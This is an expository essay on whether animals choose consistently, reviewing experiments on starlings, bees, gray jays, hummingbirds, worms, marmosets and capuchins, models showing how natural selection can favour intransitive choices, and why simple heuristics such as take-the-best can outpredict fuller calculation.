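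Caution had no advantage in this model because Wu and Pulcu defined an agent's fitness as the expected payoff of its choices, not what it happened to win. Luck therefore averaged out, as it does with separate risk, and no type could go extinct through all its members losing the same gamble. If one draw had decided the result for everyone who chose a gamble, types that took large risks would have suffered in bad generations.

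Risk-seeking had an advantage because of the rule that turned values into choices. The agents chose the option they valued more with a probability that rose with the difference in value, so they often made mistakes when two options were close. The most successful type raised the number of points to the power 1.88 and the probability to a power of about 1.86. Since the two powers are nearly equal, it ranked gambles almost exactly by expected value, but it magnified the differences between them. If two gambles have expected values of 20 and 21, the difference is 1 for an agent that uses those values directly and about 26 for the most successful type. At a moderate level of randomness, the agent that uses expected values directly picks the better gamble 73% of the time, while the most successful type picks it almost always.

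The winner had a risk-seeking utility function, but it also underrated the probability of winning by a matching amount, so overall it was hardly risk-seeking. Wu and Pulcu suggest that stronger competition leads to more risk-seeking, but across their eight summary results, the correlation between the number of competing types and the winner's risk-seeking was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.40).

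## Do animals choose consistently?

To find out how an animal chooses, researchers have to offer it the same options many times, in different combinations, and count how often it picks each one. Some animals choose much as a maximiser would. Others have shown cycles and reversals of preference that no fixed ranking can explain, although some of these may have occurred only because the animals were hungrier in one test than in another.

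### Starlings that walk or fly

Starlings can forage by walking, which uses little energy but brings in little food, or by flying, which uses a lot but brings in more. In *To walk or to fly?*, Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001) made starlings choose between the two. For each of 11 amounts of flying required for a food reward, they adjusted the amount of walking required for the same reward until the birds were indifferent. They then compared the results with the predictions of three measures that biologists use as proxies for fitness.

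The measures differ on how much walking a bird should accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, a reward contains 600 joules, the flight takes 20 seconds and burns 400 joules, and walking burns 2 joules a second.

| Measure | Definition | Value of the flight | Walk that is equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross rate | Energy gained ÷ time | 30 joules a second | 20 seconds |
| Net rate | (Energy gained − energy used) ÷ time | 10 joules a second | 50 seconds |
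| Efficiency | Energy gained ÷ energy used | 1.5 | 200 seconds |

The starlings' points of indifference between walking and flying matched net rate, which accounts for both time and energy, and fitted gross rate and efficiency much less well. Gross rate ignores the energy a bird burns, so a bird maximising it would not walk for longer than it would have to fly. A bird maximising efficiency would ignore time and walk until it had burned as much energy as the flight would have used.

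None of the three measures could explain how much the birds rested. The birds foraged for only a fraction of the available time, although foraging more would have gained them more energy. Bautista and his colleagues suggest that a foraging bird may be in more danger from predators than a resting one, while walking and flying are about equally dangerous. Danger would then affect whether a bird forages, but not whether it walks or flies to do so.

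The experiment supports predictions based on fitness, but it also brings back some circularity. The theory is that selection favours birds that forage well, but it doesn't specify how to measure foraging performance. If the starlings had chosen by efficiency, a biologist could have concluded that efficiency was the better proxy for fitness. Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, takes this objection from Kacelnik himself: a researcher who infers that a strategy maximises inclusive fitness because an animal prefers it has assumed what he set out to test.

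The objection is fair, but the result is still informative, because one formula had to fit 11 separate points and all three formulas could have failed, as they did for resting. Net rate fit best, so a researcher can now use it to predict what the birds will do in a new task, and that prediction could turn out wrong. Showing that net rate is a good proxy for fitness would take different evidence, for example that birds with higher net rates raise more young.

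### Cycles and decoys

Researchers say that an animal prefers A to B if it picks A over B more than half the time. Suppose a bird picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Weak transitivity requires the bird to pick A over C more than half the time, and strong transitivity requires it to do so at least 80% of the time.

Shafir (1994), in *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, offered 15 bees pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and volume of sugar water. Three of the bees violated even the weak version, preferring flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. This cycle cannot occur if a bee gives each flower a fixed value, but it can if the bee compares two flowers on depth and then separately on volume, because the comparison may come out differently for each pair. The other 12 bees made choices that fit either method, so the experiment shows that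 some bees compare flowers this way, but not that most do.

Thomas Waite found a more widespread pattern in gray jays, which store food for the winter. In 1997 he put raisins inside wire-mesh tubes in a Canadian park and let 12 wild jays choose between two tubes at a time. Option A was one raisin 28 cm inside the tube, B was two raisins at 42 cm, and C was three at 56 cm. A jay presumably feels less safe the further in it has to go. Each bird made 50 choices from each pair. Every bird preferred A to B and B to C, and on average they took A over B 71% of the time and B over C 82% of the time. They should therefore have preferred A to C, but they took A only 48% of the time.

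A jay might behave like this if it went further into a tube only when the extra food was worth the extra danger. One more raisin would not be enough, but two more might be. The violation was milder than the bees' cycle, because most of the jays were indifferent between A and C, which a consistent bird would have ranked. Three of the 12 jays chose C over A significantly more often than not, but a few such results could arise by chance with that many birds, and none remained significant after Waite corrected for this.

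Other experiments test how animals choose when a third option is added. Hurly and Oseen (1999), in *Context-dependent, risk-sensitive foraging preferences in wild rufous hummingbirds*, used three types of artificial flower that all provided 30 microlitres of sugar solution on average. One type always gave the same amount, one varied a little and one varied a lot. With two types on offer, the hummingbirds avoided the more variable one. With all three, they preferred the one that varied a little. Bateson and colleagues (2002) report that all four birds tested in both situations made a larger share of their visits to this flower when there were three types. That violates regularity, since adding a third type should not increase the share of visits to either of the other two.

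Even an organism without a brain can do something similar. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman gave starved slime moulds, which are single cells that creep towards food, a choice between two foods, one of which they had previously preferred. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, the slime moulds chose the preferred food much more often once a third, still worse food was available. Researchers call an inferior option a decoy if its presence changes the choice between the others. Hemingway (2021) lists similar findings in frogs and fish, but notes that the conditions that produce them are still poorly understood.

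### A cycle in a worm

The most detailed account of how a violation arises comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) put 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish, with different smells or salts towards the edges, and counted how many went to each. They tested 28 options, which were various doses of seven attractive chemicals and a neutral liquid, in all 378 pairings. The worms' choices were mostly consistent. In more than 85% of pairings, they preferred the option that had attracted them more strongly when each was offered alone.

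The worms' preferences did, however, form one robust cycle. At particular doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Such cycles were rare. Only 3% of the 243 sets of three chemicals that the researchers could classify with confidence were fully cyclic, though they warn that such percentages depend heavily on which chemicals are tested.

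A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. If a third of the worms ranked three smells X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y, then two-thirds would prefer X to Y, two-thirds Y to Z, and two-thirds Z to X. To check for this, Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had chosen thiazole over diacetyl. These worms now clearly preferred diacetyl, so they were not a minority with a different ranking.

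The ranking changed because diacetyl interferes with the worms' response to thiazole. When the researchers filled the dish with a moderate background of diacetyl, the worms went from approaching thiazole to avoiding it. A background of thiazole had no effect on their attraction to diacetyl. If the interference had been equally strong in both directions, it would have cancelled out and the ranking would have stayed the same.

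To see where this happens, the researchers used worms whose smell and taste neurons glow when active. One pair of neurons, called AWA, promotes forward movement, and another, AWC, makes the worm turn. AWA responded to both smells, but less to each when the other was in the background. AWC became more active when the worm met thiazole against a background of diacetyl, but not when the smells were swapped. A worm heading for thiazole in air that smells of diacetyl is therefore more likely to turn away. Tests on mutant worms with defects in individual neurons also suggested that specific sensory neurons were the source.

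So diacetyl changes the worm's response to thiazole at the first stage of smelling it, before the nervous system could compare the two as options. This is a physical reason to count thiazole near diacetyl as a different option from thiazole near isoamyl alcohol. Counting them separately would remove the cycle, but it would not make the worm's choices any easier to predict from a single ranking of smells.

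### Hunger as a confound

Someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later is not being inconsistent, because her appetite has changed in between. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, use this example to explain a problem with animal experiments. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them, which usually means eating. If one set of options provides more food than another, the animals will be less hungry when they choose from that set.

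In their own experiments, starlings chose between a large reward after a long delay and a small reward after a short one. Both provided 0.5 units of food per second of delay. The third option was one of two decoys, each of which provided only 0.25 units per second. One decoy was a larger reward with a longer delay, though, so birds trained with it got more to eat over a whole session, which included a minute between feeding opportunities.

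The researchers first left out the decoys and gave the birds extra food to imitate the difference in intake. The birds preferred the large reward more strongly when they had eaten less (p < 0.01), so hunger alone could shift their choice.

Then they added decoys, using two groups of six starlings. In one group, the decoys were allowed to affect how much the birds ate. These birds tended to prefer the large reward more strongly when trained with the poorer decoy (p = 0.06), and the difference grew during a session as the gap in intake widened. The researchers also compared choices made without a decoy after one kind of training with choices made with a decoy after the other, and found an apparent violation of regularity (p = 0.049). In the second group, extra feeding made up the difference in intake, and the effect of the decoys disappeared (p = 0.68).

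Within each training group, the birds chose both with and without the decoy present, after eating the same amount. Their preference did not change significantly in either group, which is the most direct evidence against the idea that decoys distort judgement. With six birds in a group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and some of its positive results are borderline. But the effects appeared where the hunger explanation predicts them and nowhere else.

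Schuck-Paim and colleagues explain the hungrier birds' stronger preference for the large reward by assuming that each extra bit of food adds less to fitness when a bird already has plenty. Choosing the option that brings in less food over time then reduces a well-fed bird's fitness less, so it can make that mistake more often. The better-fed starlings were also slower to start pecking, so they may just have paid less attention.

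The same explanation could apply to some earlier experiments. In one, some jays spent 25 trials choosing between two options of one raisin each, while others chose between one raisin and three. The first group was later more willing to go deep into a tube for three raisins. By then it had collected about 25 raisins and the second group about 62, so the first group may have needed food more. In another experiment, hummingbirds changed their preference between two flowers when a third was added. The third flower provided 59.5 joules a second, compared with 81.9 and 92.0 for the others, so the birds probably took in energy more slowly while it was there.

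Differences in the animals' state do not explain every violation, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that they do. Hurly and Oseen's flowers all held the same amount on average, so adding a third type should hardly have affected how well fed the hummingbirds were. Waite varied the order in which his jays met the three pairs, which makes it less likely that a growing hoard caused the pattern. The worms were following an innate attraction and needed no training. A violation that remains after such controls is not necessarily a mistake. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can violate both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

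Hunger can also affect how consistently an animal chooses without changing what it likes. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, gave six marmosets every pairing of five foods, such as banana and white bread, twice in each of three conditions. Of the possible sets of three choices, 15.8% formed a cycle when the monkeys had eaten their fill and 5.4% when they were hungry, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Each monkey's favourite foods stayed much the same, so the hungry monkeys seem to have followed the same ranking more closely. The starlings also preferred the better option more strongly when they had eaten less.

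### Animals that pass

Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017), in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, tested 15 female mice in a cage with four water dispensers that recognised each mouse by a chip. In one experiment the dispensers gave drops of different sizes, from 6 to 22 microlitres, and in the other they gave a drop with different probabilities, from 20% to 80%. A mouse made almost 600 visits in a typical session. The mice showed no significant violation of transitivity. Making the worst dispensers give some water instead of none did not change the mice's preference between the better two in any of eight comparisons, and every mouse satisfied regularity.

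Rivalan and colleagues conclude that animals usually choose consistently when experimenters control properly for the animals' state and information. But their own test was easy, because a mouse that prefers more water to less never has to trade one good thing against another, as a jay does when more raisins mean more danger. They point out that all but one of the violations known at the time involved options that differed in at least two ways. Hurly and Oseen's flowers, which differed only in how much they varied, do not fit that pattern well.

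An animal can also pass some of these tests and fail others. *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings* (Bateson, 2002) reports that the birds violated neither transitivity nor regularity, but their relative preference between two options still shifted when a third was present. This is possible because regularity is less demanding than a strict version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ratio of choices between two options to stay the same when a third is added. If a bird divides its choices 60 to 40 between A and B, and then 50, 20 and 30 between A, B and C, neither A nor B has become more popular, so regularity holds. But the bird now picks A two and a half times as often as B, up from one and a half times, which violates the stricter condition.

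### Capuchins that ignore extra food

Researchers sometimes also call an animal irrational for passing up food. D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025), in *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, let 12 capuchins choose between a piece of a favourite food and an identical piece plus a less favoured food. An animal shows the selective-value effect if it has no preference between the two options, as if the extra food were worth nothing. The extra food was either one the monkey liked almost as much as its favourite or one it almost never chose over the favourite. Trials were 10 or 30 seconds apart.

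As a group, the capuchins preferred the larger option in all four conditions. Individually, many did not:

| Extra food | Monkeys with no clear preference, 10-second wait | Monkeys with no clear preference, 30-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Liked almost as much | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Liked much less | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Replacing the better extra food with the worse one reduced the odds of choosing the larger option by about 70%, and the longer wait raised them by about 45%. The wait probably mattered because eating the extra piece takes time, which is more important if another chance at the favourite food is coming soon. In each of two rounds, the monkeys had the 10-second sessions before the 30-second ones, so practice may also have contributed. In control trials they could tell two pieces from one, and they had no general dislike of mixed food.

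D'Onofrio and colleagues treat economic rationality as getting the most food, but a monkey that ignores the extra piece can still be choosing consistently. It may want a dull snack when there is nothing else and not care about it when it has a treat. Ignoring the extra piece could be irrational only by the biological standard, with food as a proxy for fitness. Even that is uncertain, because the monkeys were well-fed captives and the piece was 0.02 grams of monkey chow. Some monkeys may also have had a weak preference that about 60 trials were too few to detect.

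### Are simpler animals more consistent?

In 2013 the psychologist Keith Stanovich argued that humans are sometimes less rational than other animals because their minds are more complex. On this view, a simple animal responds to a few features of its options, such as the amount of food, so it can easily rank them the same way each time. People also respond to the setting, to what others will think and to what a choice implies about them. The more their preferences depend on context, the harder they are to keep consistent.

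An example that Schuck-Paim and colleagues use for another purpose shows how this could work. A guest takes a mango from a basket that holds many mangoes and one apple, because it would be rude to take the last apple. When there are plenty of both, she takes an apple. An observer who records only the fruit will see her preference change with the contents of the basket. An animal without such manners would take the apple both times. But the guest is consistent if "the last apple" and "one of many apples" count as different options. So the example supports Stanovich's account of why people look inconsistent more than the conclusion that they are inconsistent.

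According to Zilhão, Stanovich was impressed by experiments such as one on chimpanzees by Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello. They used a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other either accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The chimpanzees nearly always proposed selfish divisions and accepted almost any offer above zero, while people often reject offers they consider unfair. This is weak evidence about consistency, because someone who would rather have nothing than be cheated can consistently reject unfair offers.

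Zilhão rejects Stanovich's argument for a more general reason. The argument assumes that well-adapted animals will choose consistently unless something like human complexity gets in the way. But animals have been observed choosing inconsistently, and some of them may improve their fitness by doing so, which shows that consistency does not simply follow from being well adapted. Zilhão concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees choose no more consistently than people.

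The worms are a good counterexample to the idea that simpler animals choose more consistently. Their choices form a cycle because their very small nervous system processes two smells with some of the same neurons, which a more complex animal might process separately. Still, Stanovich claimed only that humans are sometimes less consistent, and a few inconsistent animals cannot refute that. Zilhão's claim that animals do no better is also hard to establish. Yamada compares the 5.4% of cyclic choices his marmosets made when hungry with about 4% in an earlier study of people. That would make the two species about equally consistent, but the same marmosets produced nearly three times as many cycles after a meal. The figures also depend on the options, because any chooser will produce more cycles among things it likes about equally. A fair comparison would need people and animals in a similar state,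 choosing between options that each group finds equally hard to rank.

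## How can a well-adapted animal break the rules of consistent choice?

Breaking the rules of consistent choice may benefit an animal even when hunger does not explain the violation. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* shows this for a forager that maximises its rate of food gain. According to the University of Bristol, where the researchers work, the result depends on two assumptions: the options available now indicate which options will be available soon, and at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle. Handling time matters because an animal cannot take another item while it is handling one, for example by cracking a nut.

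### The cost of a slow meal

An animal that spends four minutes eating gives up whatever it could have found in that time. Fawcett, McNamara and Houston (2012), in *When is it adaptive to be patient?*, express this as a formula. Leaving aside the risk of losing the food before eating it, the animal should choose the option with the highest value of

R − γD,

where R is the energy the option provides, D is the time it takes, and γ is the rate at which the animal would otherwise gain energy.

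An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a cycle. Food A provides 6 units of energy and takes 4 minutes to eat, B provides 4 units in 2 minutes, and C provides 3 units in 1 minute. Where these foods occur, a searching animal finds A and C 0.4 times a minute each, but B only 0.05 times a minute. Occasionally it finds two foods side by side and can take only one. It then chooses as if those two were the only foods in the habitat.

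If the foods are A and B, each minute of searching leads on average to 2.6 units of energy and 1.7 minutes of eating. The animal therefore gains 2.6 units every 2.7 minutes, or 0.963 a minute, which is the best it can do there. At that rate, A is worth 6 − 0.963 × 4 = 2.15 units and B is worth 4 − 0.963 × 2 = 2.07, so it takes A. The other cases work the same way:

| Foods in view | Best long-run rate | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Choice |
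|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 2.15 | 2.07 | – | A |
| B and C | 0.93 | – | 2.13 | 2.07 | B |
| A and C | 1.20 | 1.20 | – | 1.80 | C |
| All three | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.77 | C |

The animal picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. With these foods, a big, slow meal is better when the animal gains less than 1 unit a minute, and a quick snack is better when it gains more. At any fixed rate, it would rank the foods consistently. But A and C are both common, so seeing them together suggests a rich habitat, where the animal does better to take the quicker C than to spend four minutes on A.

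The last row shows a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The animal chooses B when offered B and C, but chooses C when A is also available. This also violates regularity, because adding A makes the animal more likely to choose C.

The benefit of the cycle is small in this example. An animal that always ranked C first, A second and B third would make a mistake only when choosing between B and C, losing 0.07 units each time. The cycle can also do harm if the foods in view are a poor guide to the habitat. If all three foods were always around, an animal that took A over B would lose 0.45 units.

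The University of Bristol applies the same reasoning to a small property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. She may prefer house B to house A if those are the only two for sale. But if house C is also for sale, the best plan may be to buy A, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

### Food kept in reserve

An option can also affect a choice by serving as insurance. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) considers animals that have to avoid both predators and starvation. An animal with large reserves should feed where it is safe, and one with almost none should go where it is most likely to find food. Between these extremes, the best choice depends partly on which options the animal could fall back on later. The biologist Pete Trimmer showed in 2013 that this can lead an animal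 to violate regularity.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bird values options by its chance of surviving the winter. A safe food gives it a 0.8 chance. A risky food leaves it well fed half the time, when it is certain to survive, and hungry the other half, when its chance is 0.3. The risky food therefore gives it a chance of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the bird should take the safe one.

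Now add an emergency food that is plentiful but close to a hawk's nest. The bird should not go there while it has better options, but if it ends up hungry, the emergency food raises its chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.7. The risky food then gives the bird a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of survival, so the bird should take it. Although the bird has not chosen the emergency food, having it available has changed the bird's choice between the other two.

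This works only if the emergency food is likely to be there later. If the bird has an even chance of finding it when needed, the risky food is worth only 0.75, and the safe food is still better. The risky food becomes the better choice when that chance is above 75%. According to Fawcett and colleagues, if current options did not predict future ones, the presence of one option would not affect the value of another.

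A model by Waksberg and colleagues seemed to contradict this, because animals with irregular preferences outcompeted rational ones even though current options did not predict future ones. Fawcett and colleagues object that the animals in the model could not take their own energy reserves into account, so those with irregular preferences never competed against animals using the best rule.

Biologists had already been interested in such effects, and Alasdair Houston published a paper on context-dependent values in 1997. The University of Bristol says that earlier work relied on changes in the animal's state, such as its hunger, whereas the 2014 model does not. In the A, B and C example, the animal's hunger never changes, but its choices still form a cycle.

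### Choosing with a noisy brain

These examples assume that the animal calculates without error, but signals in a brain vary at random. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) argue in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* that this noise can make it useful to violate transitivity. In three experiments, they found that when people receive evidence about their options bit by bit, they discard some of the information about whichever option looks worse at each moment. The paper's term for this is selective integration.

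This predicts a cycle between options of equal value, as in this invented example:

| Option | First sample | Second sample | Third sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Y beats X in two of the three samples, Z beats Y in two, and X beats Z in two. Someone who compares X and Y and counts each losing sample at half its value scores Y at 5.5 and X at 4.5, so she prefers Y to X. By the same arithmetic, she prefers Z to Y and X to Z. In a fourth experiment, Tsetsos and colleagues gave people equally valued options arranged in this circular way, and the participants' choices violated even the weak version of transitivity.

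Selective integration reduces errors from noise that arises after the brain has registered the samples, for example when it compares the totals. If one option scores 4 in all three samples and another scores 3, the true totals are 12 and 9. Halving the losing scores changes the totals to 12 and 4.5, so a random error is less likely to reverse the order. The method can fail if the better option scores slightly lower in most samples and much higher in a few.

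People with more of this late noise relied more on selective integration, as one would expect if it compensates for the noise. This is a correlation, and people could have learned the method rather than inherited it. The cycle does no harm in the example because all three options are worth the same.

Noise may also explain why people respond to decoys. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) discusses an experiment in which people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, both worth about $10 on average. Each version of the choice also included a decoy. In one version it was a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both probability and prize. In the other it was a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second gamble in both. In about 20% of cases, people changed their choice between versions,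 each time picking the gamble that was clearly better than the decoy.

The decoy can inform someone who can't calculate the gambles' values exactly, though it would be no use to someone who could. Suppose each gamble, including the decoy, is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and she doesn't know which are worth more. Each then has an expected value of 1/2. If she notices that one gamble is better than the decoy, its expected value rises to 2/3, because it is the better of two. She has learned nothing about the other gamble, whose expected value is still 1/2, so she should choose the one that beats the decoy.

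Howes and colleagues built a model that combines such comparisons with rough estimates of value. It earned more than a model that used only the rough estimates. It also reversed its preferences in the same three of the gambling experiment's four conditions as people did.

### Are these choices really inconsistent?

In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis said that the 2014 result was neither anomalous nor surprising. He argued that the choices seem to break the rules only because the animal really has more than three options. A food that the animal can follow with another meal is a different option from the same food with nothing after it.

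Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, support this reply with an example from Amartya Sen. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. If he also offers you cocaine, you stay at home. The second offer reverses your choice between tea and home only because you learn something about him from it. You can consistently prefer tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house with it.

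They treat a simplified version of the 2014 model in the same way. An animal has 20 minutes to feed. A slow food provides 20 units of energy in 20 minutes, a rich food provides 18 units in 10 minutes, and a staple provides 8 units in 5 minutes. The slow and rich foods disappear soon after the animal finds them, whether or not it takes them. If the staple is there at the start, it stays available.

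If only the slow and rich foods are available, the animal should choose the slow food, because it would have nothing left to eat after the rich one. Between the rich food and the staple, it should choose the rich food, because it can eat the staple twice afterwards. But between the staple and the slow food, it should choose the staple, because it can eat it four times. These choices form a cycle. Offering the staple alongside the slow and rich foods also makes the animal switch from the slow food to the rich one.

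Huneman and Martens remove the inconsistency by ranking whole 20-minute sequences:

| Sequence | Energy |
|---|---|
| Rich food, then the staple twice | 34 |
| The staple four times | 32 |
| Slow food | 20 |
| Rich food, then nothing | 18 |

The animal always takes the highest-ranked sequence available, and only the set of available sequences changes. Fawcett and colleagues similarly argue that the axioms of rational choice theory are about one-off choices, but that such a choice can be between whole decision rules, each specifying what to do in every situation an animal might meet in its life. The best rule can still produce a cycle when a researcher looks only at choices between foods.

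This also weakens the money pump argument. The animal in the first example would keep paying a trader to lead it round the cycle only if it treated every offer as evidence about its habitat. An animal that could learn that the offers were not such evidence would stop paying, but one with a rigid inherited rule would not.

Redescribing options is a problem because it can make almost any behaviour consistent, including Jack's cycle in the original money pump. But Berg and Gigerenzer point out that the axioms can be too strict without it. Someone who picks an apple over an orange on Monday and an orange over an apple on Tuesday counts as irrational unless "apple on Monday" and "apple on Tuesday" are treated as different options.

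Berg and Gigerenzer also describe a shopper who has a long catalogue and little time, so she looks only at the first and last items and takes the better one. If the same items were listed in a different order, she might buy something else, which violates the axioms. But her rule is quick, and the time she saves may be worth more than a better purchase. They conclude that researchers should spend less effort measuring deviations from the axioms and more studying how animals and people actually decide and how well their methods work.

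They are right that consistency is a weak requirement once a researcher can redescribe the options freely. But a redescription can be tested if it comes from a model that also predicts when choices will change. In the first example, the cycle should disappear if the animal can gain more than 1 unit a minute whatever foods are in view, for instance because another good food is always nearby. If it doesn't, the redescription is wrong. The biologist Tanya Latty told Nature News that researchers might train animals to look for foods that disappear and reappear with different probabilities, which would be a more direct test. The predictions in such experiments come from a theory of what the animal gains by its choices, as the biological standard requires, and the axioms add little to them.

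### Selected for, or a by-product?

Huneman and Martens ask whether natural selection ever favours inconsistency itself. It would if breaking an axiom raised an animal's fitness. Selection could also favour a decision rule for other reasons, even though the rule sometimes produces inconsistent choices.

One kind of by-product comes from a mismatch between past and present environments. The hummingbirds that changed their preference when offered a third flower may have had ancestors that usually chose between only two kinds. Selection would then have had little chance to shape choices among three. Another kind comes from a trade-off. A quick rule that needs little energy and works well in common situations can spread even if it produces inconsistent choices in rare ones. Huneman and Martens see these as two ends of a continuum, because a situation that was rare in the past may be common now.

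They conclude that genuine inconsistencies can be understood as by-products, because the animal in the 2014 model is consistent once its options include what it can eat next. Its preferences between sequences of foods are consistent, but its choices between individual foods still form a cycle. It gets the most energy by choosing as it does from every pair, so it would lose food if it gave up the cycle. If a cycle means a pattern of choices between foods, selection would therefore favour it directly rather than produce it as a by-product.

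Selective integration is a better example of a by-product, because it helps by protecting against noise, and the cycles it produces don't add to that protection. Iwanir and colleagues traced a cycle in worms' choices to interference between two smells. That cycle may also be a by-product, but we don't know whether the interference has any benefit.

Huneman and Martens respond differently to apparent violations caused by shared risk, where selection favours the type with the highest expected relative fitness. They think an individual animal is very unlikely to be able to adjust its behaviour to what the whole population is doing, so they deny that the animal is biologically rational. This seems too strict, because inherited behaviour can serve an animal's fitness without the animal knowing why.

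By-product explanations are easy to invent. Huneman and Martens warn that no one can readily list every environment an animal might meet and how common each is, so a researcher can choose frequencies that make almost any rule look adaptive. Explanations based on changing food supplies have the same weakness unless they make predictions. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that some of these biases should be stronger in animals that depend on clumped, short-lived food, such as fruit or nectar, than in grazers, whose food is stable and widespread. Bees and hummingbirds, which feed on nectar, have violated the axioms in experiments, but a fair test would require giving grazers comparable choices. Researchers could also keep fruit flies or roundworms under different patterns of change for many generations and see whether their descendants choose differently.

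## When do simple rules do better than fuller calculation?

A quick rule that ignores most of the available information saves time and energy, and can also predict better than a method that uses all the information. Psychologists call such rules heuristics.

### Take-the-best and tallying

Suppose someone has to guess which of two towns has more inhabitants. She knows whether each has an airport, a university, a railway station and a professional football team. Each of these facts is a cue, meaning a sign of something she can't observe directly. A cue's validity is how often it points to the larger town when only one of the two has the feature. If the town with the university is larger in 80 out of 100 such pairs, the university cue has a validity of 80%. The numbers here are invented:

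| Cue | Validity | Town X | Town Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 90% | no | no |
| University | 80% | yes | no |
| Railway station | 70% | no | yes |
| Football team | 60% | no | yes |

Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a heuristic called take-the-best in 1996. The guesser checks the cues from most to least valid and stops at the first one that distinguishes the towns. Neither town has an airport, so she moves on to the university, which only X has. She chooses X without considering the station or the football team. Tallying uses all the cues but ignores their validity. Y has two features and X has one, so a tallier chooses Y.

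A fuller calculation would weigh the cues. A validity of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of X. The station gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of Y, and the football team 3 to 2. If the cues are independent, Y's odds multiply to 3.5 to 1, so X is slightly more likely to be larger and take-the-best is right. But suppose X had only the airport and Y had the other three features. The odds would then be 9 to 1 for X against 14 to 1 for Y, and take-the-best would wrongly choose X. Take-the-best matches the full calculation when every cue outweighs all the less valid ones combined. Psychologists call this a non-compensatory environment. Tallying matches the full calculation when all the cues are equally valid.

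People seem able to learn which kind of environment they are in. *Connecting behavioural biologists and psychologists* (Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, 2005) describes an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which participants spent about an hour judging which of two firms was more creditworthy, with feedback after each judgement. The estimated use of take-the-best rose from under 30% to about 70% where it worked better than weighing all the cues, and fell where weighing worked better.

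### Why ignoring information can help

Someone who already knew the correct weights would gain nothing in accuracy by ignoring them. In practice she has to estimate them from experience, and her estimates will be partly wrong. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far off a method's predictions are on average, across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the unpredictable part of the outcome, which no method can remove.

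A baker has two market stalls, which sell an average of 10 and 12 cakes a day, but she doesn't know these averages. Each stall's daily sales vary with a standard deviation of 6 (a variance of 36). She could predict each stall's sales from its own records, or pool their records and use one average for both. The single average is off by 1 cake at each stall, but it uses twice as many days of sales.

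| Days of records per stall | Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Separate averages | 0 | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| 4 | One average | 1 | 4.5 | 36 | 41.5 |
| 36 | Separate averages | 0 | 1 | 36 | 37 |
| 36 | One average | 1 | 0.5 | 36 | 37.5 |

With fewer than 18 days of records, the baker predicts better if she ignores which stall the sales came from, even though the stalls differ.

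Heuristics can gain accuracy in the same way. Multiple regression estimates a separate weight for every cue and allows for overlap between them. With few data, some of these weights will reflect accidents of the sample, which is called overfitting. Take-the-best needs only the order of the cues, and tallying needs only the direction of each cue, so both involve fewer estimates that could be wrong.

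Investors face a similar problem. Gigerenzer mentions the rule of dividing money equally among all available assets, which can outperform a method that won its inventor a Nobel prize. To use that method with 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. Victor DeMiguel and two co-authors calculated in 2009 that she would need about 3,000 months of data before she could expect the method to outperform equal division.

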